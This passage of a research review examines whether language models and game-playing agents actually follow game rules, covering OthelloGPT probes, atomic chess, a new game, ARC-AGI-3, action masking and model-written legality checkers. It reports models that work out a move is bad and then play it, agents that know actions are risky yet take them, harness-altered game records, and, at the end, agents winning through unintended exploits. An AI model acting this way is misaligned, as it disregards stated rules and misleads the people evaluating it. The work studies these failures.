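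The difference matters most for unusual positions, where a collection of rules can have gaps but a correct general procedure still works. Lin and colleagues suggest that OthelloGPT's rare illegal predictions may come from such gaps, but they had not yet tested this.

### Legal moves without a coherent board

A model's predictions can also be almost always legal even if it doesn't represent the board at all, which is a much more serious failure. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) illustrates this with a simplified version of Connect Four, in which players fill a grid with seven columns and a move is illegal only if its column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

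Vafa and colleagues tested whether models treat a position the same way regardless of the moves that led to it. They took pairs of move lists that lead to the same Othello board. For each pair, they sampled 30 continuations to which the model assigned high probability after the first list. The model failed on the pair if it assigned low probability to any part of a continuation after the second list. They applied this test to two versions of OthelloGPT that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on games from human championships. The version trained on random games passed 98% of the time, and the championship version almost never passed.

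The test is strict because one mismatch in 30 continuations counts as a failure. It also treats a move as rejected when the model gives it a probability below 1%, which could happen to a legal move that experts rarely play. A second experiment avoids this problem by checking only whether moves are legal. When the championship version chose every move itself, it produced legal games. When each move had a 1% chance of being replaced with a random legal one, only 66% of its games were legal, and at a replacement rate of 10%, 5% were. At the 1% rate, a little under half of 60-move games would contain a replacement, so roughly three-quarters of those games included an illegal move. The version trained on random games produced legal games at least 96% of the time at every replacement rate.

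This result is consistent with the probe findings above, most of which come from the version trained on random games. Vafa and colleagues take it as a sign that random data help a model recover a game's structure. However, that version was also trained on far more data, 20 million random games against about 112,000 championship games, so the variety of moves may not be the whole explanation.

Larger language models can show a similar mismatch. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about how three people were seated, and it solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two different clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues after both in only 21% of cases.

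### Detecting illegal moves from the inside

If a network represents the board, its activations might also show when a move has broken the rules. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tested this on the version of OthelloGPT trained on random games. They divide illegal moves into three classes, which the opening position shown above can illustrate with Black to move:

- **Occupied square:** Black plays D4, which already holds a disc.
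- **No flanking:** Black plays A1, which is empty but flanks nothing.
- **Wrong turn:** Black plays E3, which would be legal for White but not for Black.

The third class is a special case of the second, since a wrong-turn move flanks nothing for the player who makes it. Cao and colleagues separate the two because the network can distinguish them only if it represents whose turn it is.

OthelloGPT first generated 1,000 games, sampling each move from its predicted probabilities. The cumulative probability of an illegal move stayed low, reaching 7.1% by move 58. This is the chance of an illegal move at any point up to then, but it covers only games that were still legal, which leaves out many of those in which the network was most likely to err. A direct count found an illegal move in 11.5% of the games, or about one first violation in every 500 moves. That rate is well above Li and colleagues'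 0.01%, probably in large part because they checked only the most likely move, while random sampling sometimes picks an unlikely one.

Cao and colleagues then checked whether the network registers the effect of a move. They used a compact type of probe from *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026), which represents squares and disc ownership separately. In 1,000 positions, they compared a move that flips a particular disc with another legal move that does not. The probe's reading of the disc's owner differed sharply between the two moves, as the flanking rule requires.

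Linear probes trained on legal and illegal moves separated the two with 89% accuracy. The probes read the activations after the sixth of the network's eight layers, just after the network had received the move. A version that also classified the type of violation was right 78% of the time. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, which is surprising because a repeated square is the easiest violation to spot in a list of moves.

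Training such a probe requires labelled examples of illegal moves. Cao and colleagues also built a detector that does without them by measuring how far the activations shift from one move to the next. If *zₜ* is the list of 512 activations at move *t*, the step length is

*dₜ* = ‖*zₜ* − *zₜ₋₁*‖,

the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists. Typical step lengths change over the course of a game, so the detector compares each one with legal games at the same move number:

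*gₜ* = −(*dₜ* − *μₜ*) / *σₜ*.

Here *μₜ* and *σₜ* are the mean and standard deviation of the step length in those games. The minus sign gives shorter steps higher scores, because the steps tend to be unusually short after a violation. It is not obvious why this should be so. Finally, the detector takes the average of *g* over the four steps beginning at move *t*, subtracts the average over the four steps before it, and multiplies the difference by √2:

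*Sₜ* = √2 × (average of *gₜ* to *gₜ₊₃* − average of *gₜ₋₄* to *gₜ₋₁*).

Suppose legal games have a mean step length of 20 at some point, with a standard deviation of 2. A step of 17 then has a score of *g* = 1.5. If *g* averages 0.9 from the suspect move onwards and 0.1 before it, *S* is about 1.13. This is above Cao and colleagues' preferred threshold of 0.618, so the detector would flag the move, but only after three more moves. That is too late for a harness that has to decide whether to accept the move.

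AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The detector's AUROC was about 0.68 overall, with 0.76 for moves that flank nothing and 0.60 for occupied squares. The trained probe reached 0.94, so the activations contain much more information about legality than the step length captures.

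The detector improved to about 0.75 when Cao and colleagues measured the steps in the output of a gated sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, from which it can approximately reconstruct the originals. Here the list had 8,192 features, with roughly 200 active at a time. The gated type computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Cao and colleagues compared eight types on the same 500 games, so the best score may be slightly too high.

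A more important limitation is that OthelloGPT did not choose the illegal moves in these tests. The researchers took legal games and replaced one move in each with an illegal one. When the network makes an illegal move of its own, it may do so because it has misrepresented the board. Its activations might then represent the move as legal, leaving little for the detector to find. Cao and colleagues also did not edit the activations to test whether the directions found by their legality probes affect the network's choices. There is good evidence that OthelloGPT uses its board representation, but no comparable evidence yet that it uses this information about illegality.

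### Why rare violations are hard to flag

An AUROC well above chance does not guarantee a useful alarm. If a fraction *r* of moves are illegal, and the detector flags a fraction *h* of the illegal moves and *f* of the legal ones, the share of alarms that are real is

*rh* / (*rh* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

Suppose that 1% of moves are illegal, and a detector catches 60% of them but also flags 25% of legal moves. Out of 10,000 moves, it would flag 60 of the 100 illegal moves and 2,475 of the 9,900 legal ones. Only 60 of its 2,535 alarms, about 2.4%, would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 25% to about 0.6%.

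These assumed rates are close to the detector's measured performance. At the preferred threshold, it caught 65.8% of illegal moves and flagged 31.7% of legal ones. If 1% of moves were illegal, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Illegal moves are rarer than that in OthelloGPT's own games. At a rate of one in 500, about 0.4% of alarms would be real, even if the detector worked as well on the network's own mistakes as on inserted ones.

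Such a detector is unnecessary in Othello, because a rule engine can check every move exactly. It would be more useful where no program can decide whether an action breaks a rule, but its false alarm rate would be harder to measure there.

### Recognising impossible positions

Outside researchers usually cannot read the activations of commercial language models, so they have to infer what these models represent from their answers. One way is to present an illegal chess position. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six models 500 such positions in *Beyond Accuracy*, for example with two white kings, no black king or a white pawn on the first row. The prompt asked the models to evaluate each position, but to check it first and give no score if it was illegal.

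Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 96.0% of the positions, GPT-5.1 90.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79.2%, Kimi K2 Turbo 74.0%, Grok 4.1 Fast 55.6% and DeepSeek Chat 44.2%. Of Kimi's 130 misses, 41 were technical failures. Gemini was the only model that reasoned before answering, which may have helped, but Hu and colleagues did not test any model both with and without reasoning. All six models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

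A high rejection rate is not enough to show that a model recognises illegal positions, because a model that rejected everything would score 100%. In another test, Hu and colleagues rotated 500 legal positions without pawns by 180 degrees, which keeps them legal. Across the six models, 44% of answers called these legal positions illegal or impossible. The positions were unusual even before rotation, but the models declined to evaluate only 12% of the unrotated versions.

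In 818 of the answers that wrongly called a rotated position illegal, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king. Every position had exactly one king of each colour. The models were apparently applying a correct rule to a board they had misread.

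## Playing under changed or unfamiliar rules

Language models have seen so much chess in training that they can often find a good legal move without reasoning from the rules. Their moves look the same whether they are applying the rules or repeating familiar play. Changing a rule so that the familiar move becomes a mistake can show which they are doing, because a player has to use the new rule to avoid that mistake reliably.

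### Atomic chess

Atomic chess has the same board, pieces and notation as ordinary chess, but every capture causes an explosion that removes the captured piece, the capturing piece and any pieces other than pawns on the eight surrounding squares. A player whose king explodes loses at once. Players may not blow up their own king, so a king can never capture. The variant changes the legal-move function *L* a little and the transition function *T* a lot, and adds a new way for the game to end.

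In the position below, White is to move. Capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's.

```
8  .  .  .  .  .  .  k  .
7  .  .  .  .  .  p  p  p
6  .  b  .  .  .  .  .  .
5  .  .  .  q  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
3  .  .  .  .  .  Q  .  .
2  .  .  .  .  .  P  P  P
1  .  .  .  .  .  .  K  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

In ordinary chess, White should play Qxd5 (queen takes on d5), which wins an undefended queen. Taking the pawn on f7 instead would be a serious mistake, because Black would take the white queen. In atomic chess, where captures cause explosions, Qxf7 wins immediately because the black king stands next to f7. Qxd5 is still legal, but it removes both queens and lets Black win with Bxf2, since that explosion reaches the white king on g1.

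### Positions where the two sets of rules conflict

*Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization* (Co and Konuganti, 2026) describes a test of 200 positions in which the best move under ordinary chess rules is a severe blunder under atomic rules. Co and Konuganti's *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* reports that half the positions came from ordinary games and half from atomic games on the chess website Lichess. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 chose moves in the same positions under both sets of rules.

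The test scores each move by how much it reduces the player's expected winning percentage, or Win%. Kolasani and colleagues use a common formula for converting a chess engine's evaluation into such a percentage, which simplifies to

Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368*c*)).

Here *c* is the player's advantage in hundredths of a pawn. An even position gives 50%, an advantage of three pawns about 75%, and a disadvantage of three pawns about 25%. A move that turns a three-pawn advantage into a three-pawn disadvantage lowers the percentage by about 50 points. Co and Konuganti's scale may differ in detail, but it is also meant to make losses under the two sets of rules comparable.

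*Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, by Co and Konuganti, reports that the models lost on average 2.1 to 4.6 times as much Win% under atomic rules as under ordinary rules. This happened even when the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task, stated the atomic rule word for word. The ratio does not show how large the losses were. A ratio of 4.6 could mean losses of 2 points per move under ordinary rules and 9.2 under atomic rules, or losses of 10 and 46.

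In *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, Co and Konuganti report that the models' play collapsed when the prompt omitted the rule, so the models did make some use of it. At higher reasoning effort settings, the models lost less under atomic rules but still did worse than in ordinary chess.

These four workshop papers differ mainly in emphasis. They cover the same two models and give the same range of ratios, so they are best treated as one piece of evidence rather than four.

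### Refuting a move and then playing it

Co and Konuganti also read the models' written reasoning and found a recurring pattern they call unpropagated refutation. A model correctly works out that a move is bad under atomic rules, then plays it anyway. In the position above, a model would write that Qxd5 removes both queens and lets Black blow up the king on g1, and then answer Qxd5.

A model that does this can evidently apply the rule to a particular move, but its final choice does not reflect that conclusion. Because the model already has the rule, restating it more clearly would probably not fix the problem.

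The evidence for the pattern is qualitative, and some of the cases have other possible explanations. A model might reject a move, wrongly decide that every alternative is worse, and return to it. In that case, the model would have misjudged the alternatives, but its choice would still follow from its reasoning. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how a model arrives at its answer, so a written refutation may never have had much influence on the move.

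*Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess* describes the model as taking an action that it has found to violate the stated rule. This is not quite right, because Qxd5 is a legal move in atomic chess (it is in *L(s)*), so a player who chooses it has played badly without breaking any rule. The Win% figures therefore measure how well a model uses a rule's consequences, and give little evidence of whether it would knowingly do something prohibited.

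*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* offers a closer parallel, though it is not about games. The study tested whether agents know that certain actions are risky, can spot the risk in a record of actions, and avoid such actions themselves. Agents passed more than 98% of the knowledge tests. Their pass rate fell by more than 23% when they had to spot risks in records of actions, and they passed fewer than 26% of the behaviour tests. The gap persisted in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

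### What the choice of positions does to the result

Co and Konuganti deliberately chose positions that punish familiar play, so the ratios do not describe atomic chess in general. Without this selection, the difference between the two sets of rules was hidden. This supports their explanation, because if the models were simply much worse at atomic chess, the gap should also appear in ordinary atomic positions.

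But the selection may also have picked out positions where any player's mistakes do serious damage. A single capture next to a king can end an atomic game, so one careless move tends to do a lot of harm. The test also deliberately includes only positions with at least one severe atomic blunder available. A weak player with no habits from ordinary chess might also lose more Win% under atomic rules in these positions.

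A useful control would test equally dangerous positions in which the atomic blunder is not the best move in ordinary chess. If models avoided those blunders much more often, memorised play would be the likely cause of the original ones. Without this control, the results are good evidence that these two models did not reliably follow a stated rule through to its consequences, but weaker evidence that memorised play was the reason.

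Networks trained specifically on chess also seem to find it easier to make legal moves in new situations than to play well in them. *Out-of-Distribution Study of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* tested such a network on positions and variants absent from its training. The network consistently made legal moves, but it was less able to adapt its strategy, and it played worse than conventional programs that search ahead.

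### Legal moves in a brand-new game

Changing one rule of chess leaves most of the game familiar. For *Legal Is Not Good*, Lucca (2026) instead wrote a new strategy game, hexfolk, in November 2026, so no model could have seen its rules or positions in training. Two players each start with a capital city and one warrior on an island of hexagonal tiles. They earn money from cities, buy units and technologies, and win by capturing the enemy capital or having the higher score after 30 rounds.

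Lucca pre-registered the study, meaning that he recorded his questions and expected answers before running the games. Two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, played in two ways. In one, they wrote their action as free text. In the other, they saw a numbered list of the legal actions and could answer only with a number from it. An invalid action ended the player's turn, with no second attempt.

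He also tested two "decision models", which assign a probability to each option on a supplied list instead of writing text. The opponents included a program that picks legal actions at random and another that follows a short list of priorities, such as capturing when possible and otherwise keeping units at cities.

| Player | How it chose | Invalid actions | Wins against random play | Wins against the priority list |
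|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free text | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Legal list | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Ministral 3B | Free text | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 3B | Legal list | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini decision model | Legal list | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Nimble decision model | Legal list | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Search program | Legal list | 0% | 100% | 95% |

Llama won 5 of 50 games against random play, drew 8 and lost 37, even though it could choose only legal actions. Lucca had expected the language models to beat random play under this restriction. In *ChessArena*, a random program also did well against language models, but nearly all its wins came from their forfeits. Forfeits don't explain Llama's losses, because its games had no forfeits or illegal actions.

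Llama and Ministral did very little, which partly explains their poor results. A player can take several actions per turn and must choose "end turn" to finish. The random program took an average of 2.8 other actions per turn, while Llama took 0.9 and Ministral 0.4, often leaving money unspent. Inactivity can't fully explain the results, because Qwen 2.5 7B, which Lucca ran on his own computer, took about as many actions as the random program and still did not beat it.

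"End turn" always came last on the list of options, so Lucca shuffled the list for Qwen and a local copy of Llama to check whether the order explained the results. Both models ended their turns more readily, but neither's win rate changed by more than chance could explain. Lucca concludes that small models lose to random play whatever the order. That is slightly too strong for Llama, which won 9 games and lost 20 with the shuffled list, a difference that does not meet the study's own standard for calling one player better.

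The free-text results show more directly how the models handle stated rules. In early trials, many illegal actions were attempts to train a unit in a city that already had one on its tile, which the prompt had not prohibited. Lucca added this rule to the prompt before the main tests, but attempts to break it still made up 75% of Llama's invalid actions and 43% of Ministral's. The 98% totals may exaggerate the number of separate mistakes, since an invalid action leaves a player's own position almost unchanged and the model may well repeat it next turn.

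All of these language models are small, and Lucca did not test any leading model. The same models also did not play a familiar game in the same harness, so the study cannot show how much of their weakness came from the game being new.

Writing new games by hand is slow. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generates two-player betting games on demand, so evaluators can keep testing models on games that are not in their training data.

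### When nobody states the rules

Players of atomic chess and hexfolk receive written rules, but agents in ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games from the ARC Prize Foundation, have to discover the rules themselves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions at each step. It isn't told what the cells represent, what the actions do or how to win, so it has to act, watch what changes and revise its guesses.

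The score compares the number of actions an agent needs on each level with a human baseline. To score 100%, an agent must complete every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. An agent can therefore lose points by exploring too much, even if it eventually works out the rules.

Early results were very poor, partly because models again relied on their knowledge of familiar games. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that models mistook the new games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and then wasted actions on the wrong theory. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout and scored zero on it.

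Models also failed to act on correct observations. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 found by its sixth step that one action rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to reproduce the target picture. This resembles unpropagated refutation because a correct local finding did not guide the model's next actions.

A model could win a level without understanding it. In another game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing objects, but the model kept acting on its theory and never recovered.

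Scores rose very quickly after that, but they depend heavily on the harness. ARC Prize now uses two. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features from the model's developer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, give results for both.

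| Model | Date (2026) | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 97.7% score for Claude Fable 5.2 but not the harness used. It is almost certainly a Provider Adapter score, since the figures for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra in the same list are Provider Adapter scores.

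GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that much of the remaining difficulty is in retaining what the model has learned. With the Standard harness, raising its reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its score from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, including none. At maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

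This rapid progress also means the atomic chess results may be outdated. Co and Konuganti tested GPT-5.4, a predecessor of the model that scored 0.43% in May, and newer models may have a much smaller gap between ordinary and atomic chess, or none. Success at discovering rules in simple grid games does not guarantee this, however, because a model in ARC-AGI-3 can try an action and see what happens. A model given a single atomic chess position gets no such feedback, and decades of recorded chess bias it towards the wrong move.

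### Writing down the discovered rules

Some agents do better because their harness makes them test and record their guesses. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official harness. Its score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and condense long conversations, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan. The same model scored 95.35% with Schema. That score is somewhat inflated because the researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher effort setting and kept the better result.

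*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller system that works in a similar way without internet access. It tries short batches of actions and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, using an open-weight model on a single graphics card.

These agents learn how the software behaves. ARC-AGI-3 supplies the legal actions, so an agent with a wrong theory of the game wastes moves but breaks no rule. Experimenting cannot reveal a norm that the software does not enforce, because a prohibited action that works looks just like a permitted one. To learn such a norm, an agent needs other evidence, such as what other players avoid or punish.

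## Blocking illegal moves with software

An agent can play legally without knowing the rules if software blocks its illegal moves. Designers have three main ways to do this. They can offer the agent only legal moves, set the probability of every illegal move to zero, or check each proposed move and ask for another if it is illegal. In each case the software works out the legal moves, *L(s)*, so a perfect record of legal play may be little evidence that the agent knows the rules.

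### Legal lists and repeated requests

A harness can restrict a language model to legal moves by numbering them and accepting only a number in reply, as in Lucca's tests with hexfolk. Listing the legal moves in the prompt without restricting the reply does not fully prevent illegal moves, since some models in *ChessArena* still wrote a few.

In *Create an LLM Harness*, its instructions for connecting models to games, Kaggle advises against giving models lists of legal moves because a list encourages a model to pick mechanically instead of thinking about the position. A list can also remove part of the challenge. In checkers, for example, a player who can capture must do so, and noticing this is part of playing well. Kaggle makes an exception for legal moves that a model cannot work out from what it can see.

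Kaggle's software instead prompts the model again after an illegal reply, but by default it calls the model at most twice in total. The code that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use for Game Arena also offers majority voting, which sends the model the same prompt several times and checks only the most common answer. If that answer is illegal, the model fails the game.

Checking moves keeps illegal ones off the board, but it cannot make a model produce a legal one. The harness therefore needs a policy for failed attempts, and a bad policy can make game records misleading. Kaggle's guide to reviewing harnesses describes software that searched a model's written reasoning for a legal move whenever its stated answer was illegal or missing. If a model wrote that it had considered g8 but would play h8, and h8 was illegal, the harness played g8. In Havannah, a board game about connecting stones,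 harnesses replaced illegal answers this way 7,477 times, affecting 1,481 of 2,008 games. The records showed legal moves that the models had not chosen and had sometimes rejected. Kaggle now tells developers to ask the model again instead.

### Masking

Action masking sets the probability of illegal moves to zero. It suits networks that score every action in a fixed list, where most actions may be unavailable at any given moment. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) reports that the list for the video game Dota 2 had 1,837,080 entries.

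Let *z*(*a*) be the network's score for action *a*, and let *v*(*s*, *a*) be 1 if *a* is in *L(s)* and 0 if it is not. The masked probability of choosing *a* is

*π*(*a* | *s*) = *e*^*z*(*a*) × *v*(*s*, *a*) / Σ *e*^*z*(*b*) × *v*(*s*, *b*),

where the sum runs over every action *b* in the list. The factor *v* removes the illegal actions, and dividing by the sum renormalises the rest, which means that it scales their probabilities to add up to 1.

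Take the rook endgame from Game Arena's prompt again, and suppose a network scores just four moves for Black:

| Move | Legal? | Score | *e*^score | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kg3 | No | 3 | 20.09 | 64.4% | 0% |
| Rh5 | Yes | 2 | 7.39 | 23.7% | 66.5% |
| b4 | Yes | 1 | 2.72 | 8.7% | 24.5% |
| Ke3 | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | 3.2% | 9.0% |

The mask blocks an illegal king move that the network would otherwise choose nearly two-thirds of the time, and the network usually gives checkmate instead. The relative probabilities of the legal moves don't change, so Rh5 is still about 2.7 times as likely as b4.

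Masking also affects what the network learns. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the scores based on which actions led to reward. Huang and Ontañón show that a masked action contributes nothing to this adjustment. Training with the mask might therefore teach the network to prefer Rh5 to b4, but it would not teach the network that Kg3 is illegal.

An alternative to masking illegal actions is to let the agent try them and penalise it when it does. Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods in a small strategy game where agents harvest resources. Agents trained with a mask reached the target score of 40 on every map, from 4 × 4 squares to 24 × 24. Agents trained with the best penalty also reached 40 on the smallest map, but no penalised agents averaged more than 1 on the larger maps.

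*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this difference. Suppose an agent must walk down a corridor and then descend a staircase. "Descend" is useless everywhere in the corridor, so training makes the agent less likely to choose it there. The network uses many of the same weights in every position, so the agent also becomes less likely to descend at the staircase, even before first reaching it. In Craftax, a game of exploration and crafting with 43 actions, the probability of descending when it was possible fell from about 2.3% to below 0.01% early in training. Agents without a mask eventually recovered, and the best type scored 43.9, compared with 45.6 for the same type with a mask.

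### Taking the mask away

An agent that learned the rules while training with a mask should still choose mostly legal actions without it. Huang and Ontañón tested this by removing the mask after training. On the largest map, the average score fell from 40 to 17.4, and the agents selected an invalid unit about 150 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps. They had learned something useful about harvesting but relied on the mask to limit their commands to units that could carry them out.

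Zabounidis and colleagues found a larger drop in Craftax. Their masked agents chose valid actions 100% of the time, but the best type's score fell from 45.6 to −0.9 when the researchers replaced the true mask with the network's own predictions of which actions were valid. The test was harsh because these agents had never been trained to make such predictions, so the replacement mask probably blocked useful actions and allowed useless ones.

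The remedy was to train the network to predict which actions were valid while it learned to play with the true mask. The same type of agent then scored 43.2 using its own predictions. The network could therefore do much of the task of recognising valid actions itself, although the agent still scored higher with the true mask, at 48.8.

### A model that writes its own checker

Masking and checking both need a program that decides whether a move is legal. Programmers usually write it by hand for each game, but in *AutoHarness*, researchers at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Flash write it. They did this because 78% of the model's chess losses in Game Arena came from illegal moves. That figure describes an old model. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess leaderboard, with much better results than the 2.5 generation, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with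 Game Arena*.

Gemini 2.5 Flash writes two Python functions. `propose_action()` takes the text of the current position and returns a move. `is_legal_action()` takes a position and a move and returns true or false. The researchers removed any list of available moves from the text so the code could not copy one.

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The code plays in ten copies of the game, for up to 1,000 steps. Play stops when the code crashes or makes a move that the game rejects.
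2. The software collects up to five failed steps, with the game's error messages.
3. Gemini receives the failures and the existing code, and writes a new version.

The type of error determines which functions Gemini revises. Suppose `propose_action()` returns Kg3 in the rook endgame and the game rejects it. If `is_legal_action()` had approved the move, both functions were wrong, and Gemini revises both. If `is_legal_action()` had correctly rejected the move, Gemini revises only `propose_action()`.

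*AutoHarness* gives no rule for the opposite mistake, in which the checker rejects a legal move. The training score is the share of the code's moves that are legal, so a program that never castled, and whose checker rejected all castling, could still score 100%. It would keep the model's moves legal but prevent the model from castling.

A new version is not always better than the last, so the software keeps all the versions in a tree, where each one branches from the version it revised. It chooses which to refine next by Thompson sampling, which means it makes a random guess at how promising each version is, based on that version's share of legal moves, and picks the one with the highest guess. The software will usually pick a version that plays legally 90% of the time over one at 60%, but it sometimes picks the weaker one. This helps when the stronger version has a flawed design that small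 repairs cannot fix.

Training stops when every move is legal or time runs out. It took an average of 14.5 rounds across the 32 games that the researchers later used to test playing strength. Nineteen games needed fewer than ten rounds, while Othello took 62 and chess 64. Luck seems to have played a large part, since the standard version of the board game Breakthrough took two rounds and a version on a smaller board took 136.

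### How well the checker worked

The researchers tested the finished code on 145 one-player and two-player games, with ten new runs of 1,000 steps for each game. Every action was legal. If the steps were independent, 10,000 legal actions in a row would make a true error rate above about 0.03% unlikely for a given game. However, steps within a game are not independent, and the bound applies only to the kinds of position and move that came up in the tests.

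During play, Gemini proposes a move and `is_legal_action()` checks it. If the move is rejected, the harness prompts Gemini again with a warning. *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (Murphy, 2026), a set of slides by one of the researchers, lists results for 22 two-player games in which Gemini 2.5 Flash alone often made illegal moves. Without the harness, 84.0% of its moves were legal in chess and 76.1% in Stratego, compared with 100% in all 22 games with the harness.

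The harness was less reliable in one-player games. It greatly reduced illegal moves, but Gemini still made some in seven of the 16 games. In the fifteen puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order, 96.6% of Gemini's moves were legal with the harness, compared with 84.7% without it. A likely explanation is that Gemini proposed kinds of illegal move that were never tried in training, so the checker had not been tested on them.

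Fewer illegal moves led to better results. Over 16 two-player games, with 40 matches of each, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the harness won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. Flash with the harness won 64.8% of its matches against Flash without it.

Some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's wins over Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been forfeits, because Pro played without a checker and, as Murphy notes, an illegal move means an immediate loss in multiplayer games. These win rates therefore do not show that the harness made Flash a better strategist than Pro. A match in which both models had the same checker would compare their skill without forfeits for illegal moves.

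### Replacing the model with code

The researchers also tried doing without the language model during play. In this version, `propose_action()` has to choose a good move as well as a legal one, and its choice goes straight to the game. The training score is 0 if the program makes an illegal move. Otherwise it is

*H* = 0.5 + 0.5*r*,

where *r* is the game's final reward, from 0 to 1. A program that plays legally and earns nothing scores 0.5, which is still better than any program that breaks a rule. One that earns a reward of 0.6 scores 0.8.

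Training took longer, averaging 89.4 rounds. The resulting programs made no illegal moves in any of the 16 one-player games and earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. Running the programs cost almost nothing, while the tests of GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning cost about $640.

The lead over GPT-5.2 comes from only a few games. The programs did better in three, worse in five and equally well in eight. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort made only legal moves in 14 of the 16 games without any harness, so a stronger model may need a checker much less. Its worst exception was a peg-jumping puzzle, where only 77.8% of its moves were legal.

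*AutoHarness* tested this version only on one-player games, because a good move in a two-player game often depends on what the opponent is likely to do. To handle that, a fixed program would need to look ahead, which requires code that predicts the next state. `is_legal_action()` is much simpler because it predicts only whether the game will accept a move.

### Whose compliance is it?

A claim that an agent always plays legally may be true of the model and its software together but false of the model alone. Writing the checker did not change Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, so without the checker the model should be expected to make illegal moves at the same rate as before. This may not matter to a competition organiser who controls the harness, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to use the model elsewhere because of its record in games.

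Gemini could write code to enforce rules that it often broke when choosing moves. However, it wrote the code with the help of the game's error messages. Some of the information in the finished checker therefore came from the game, which makes the code an imperfect measure of Gemini's own knowledge of the rules.

That also means the checker can learn to reject only breaches that the code produces during training and the game reports. If the engine wrongly accepts a move, training won't teach the checker to reject it. The same is true of an instruction that the engine does not enforce, such as the chess teacher's ban on an early mate, so training would count a premature Rh5 as a success.

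## Winning by means the game did not intend

Even when a harness blocks every illegal move, an agent can still win in ways the organisers did not intend if the software permits them and the score rewards them.

An agent that tries only to maximise its score will look for the highest-scoring complete course of play that the software permits, whether or not the organisers intended it. The organisers get what they want if they intended that way of playing; otherwise, it is an exploit.

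Organisers can respond by changing the software so that *P* no longer contains the exploit, by changing the scoring so that the exploit no longer helps, or by telling the agent not to use it. An instruction works only if the agent understands and follows it, while the other two remedies don't depend on the agent's cooperation. All three are hard to apply in advance because organisers can rarely write out *I* in full, and they often discover that a strategy lies outside *I* only when an agent uses that strategy.

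### A racing boat that went in circles

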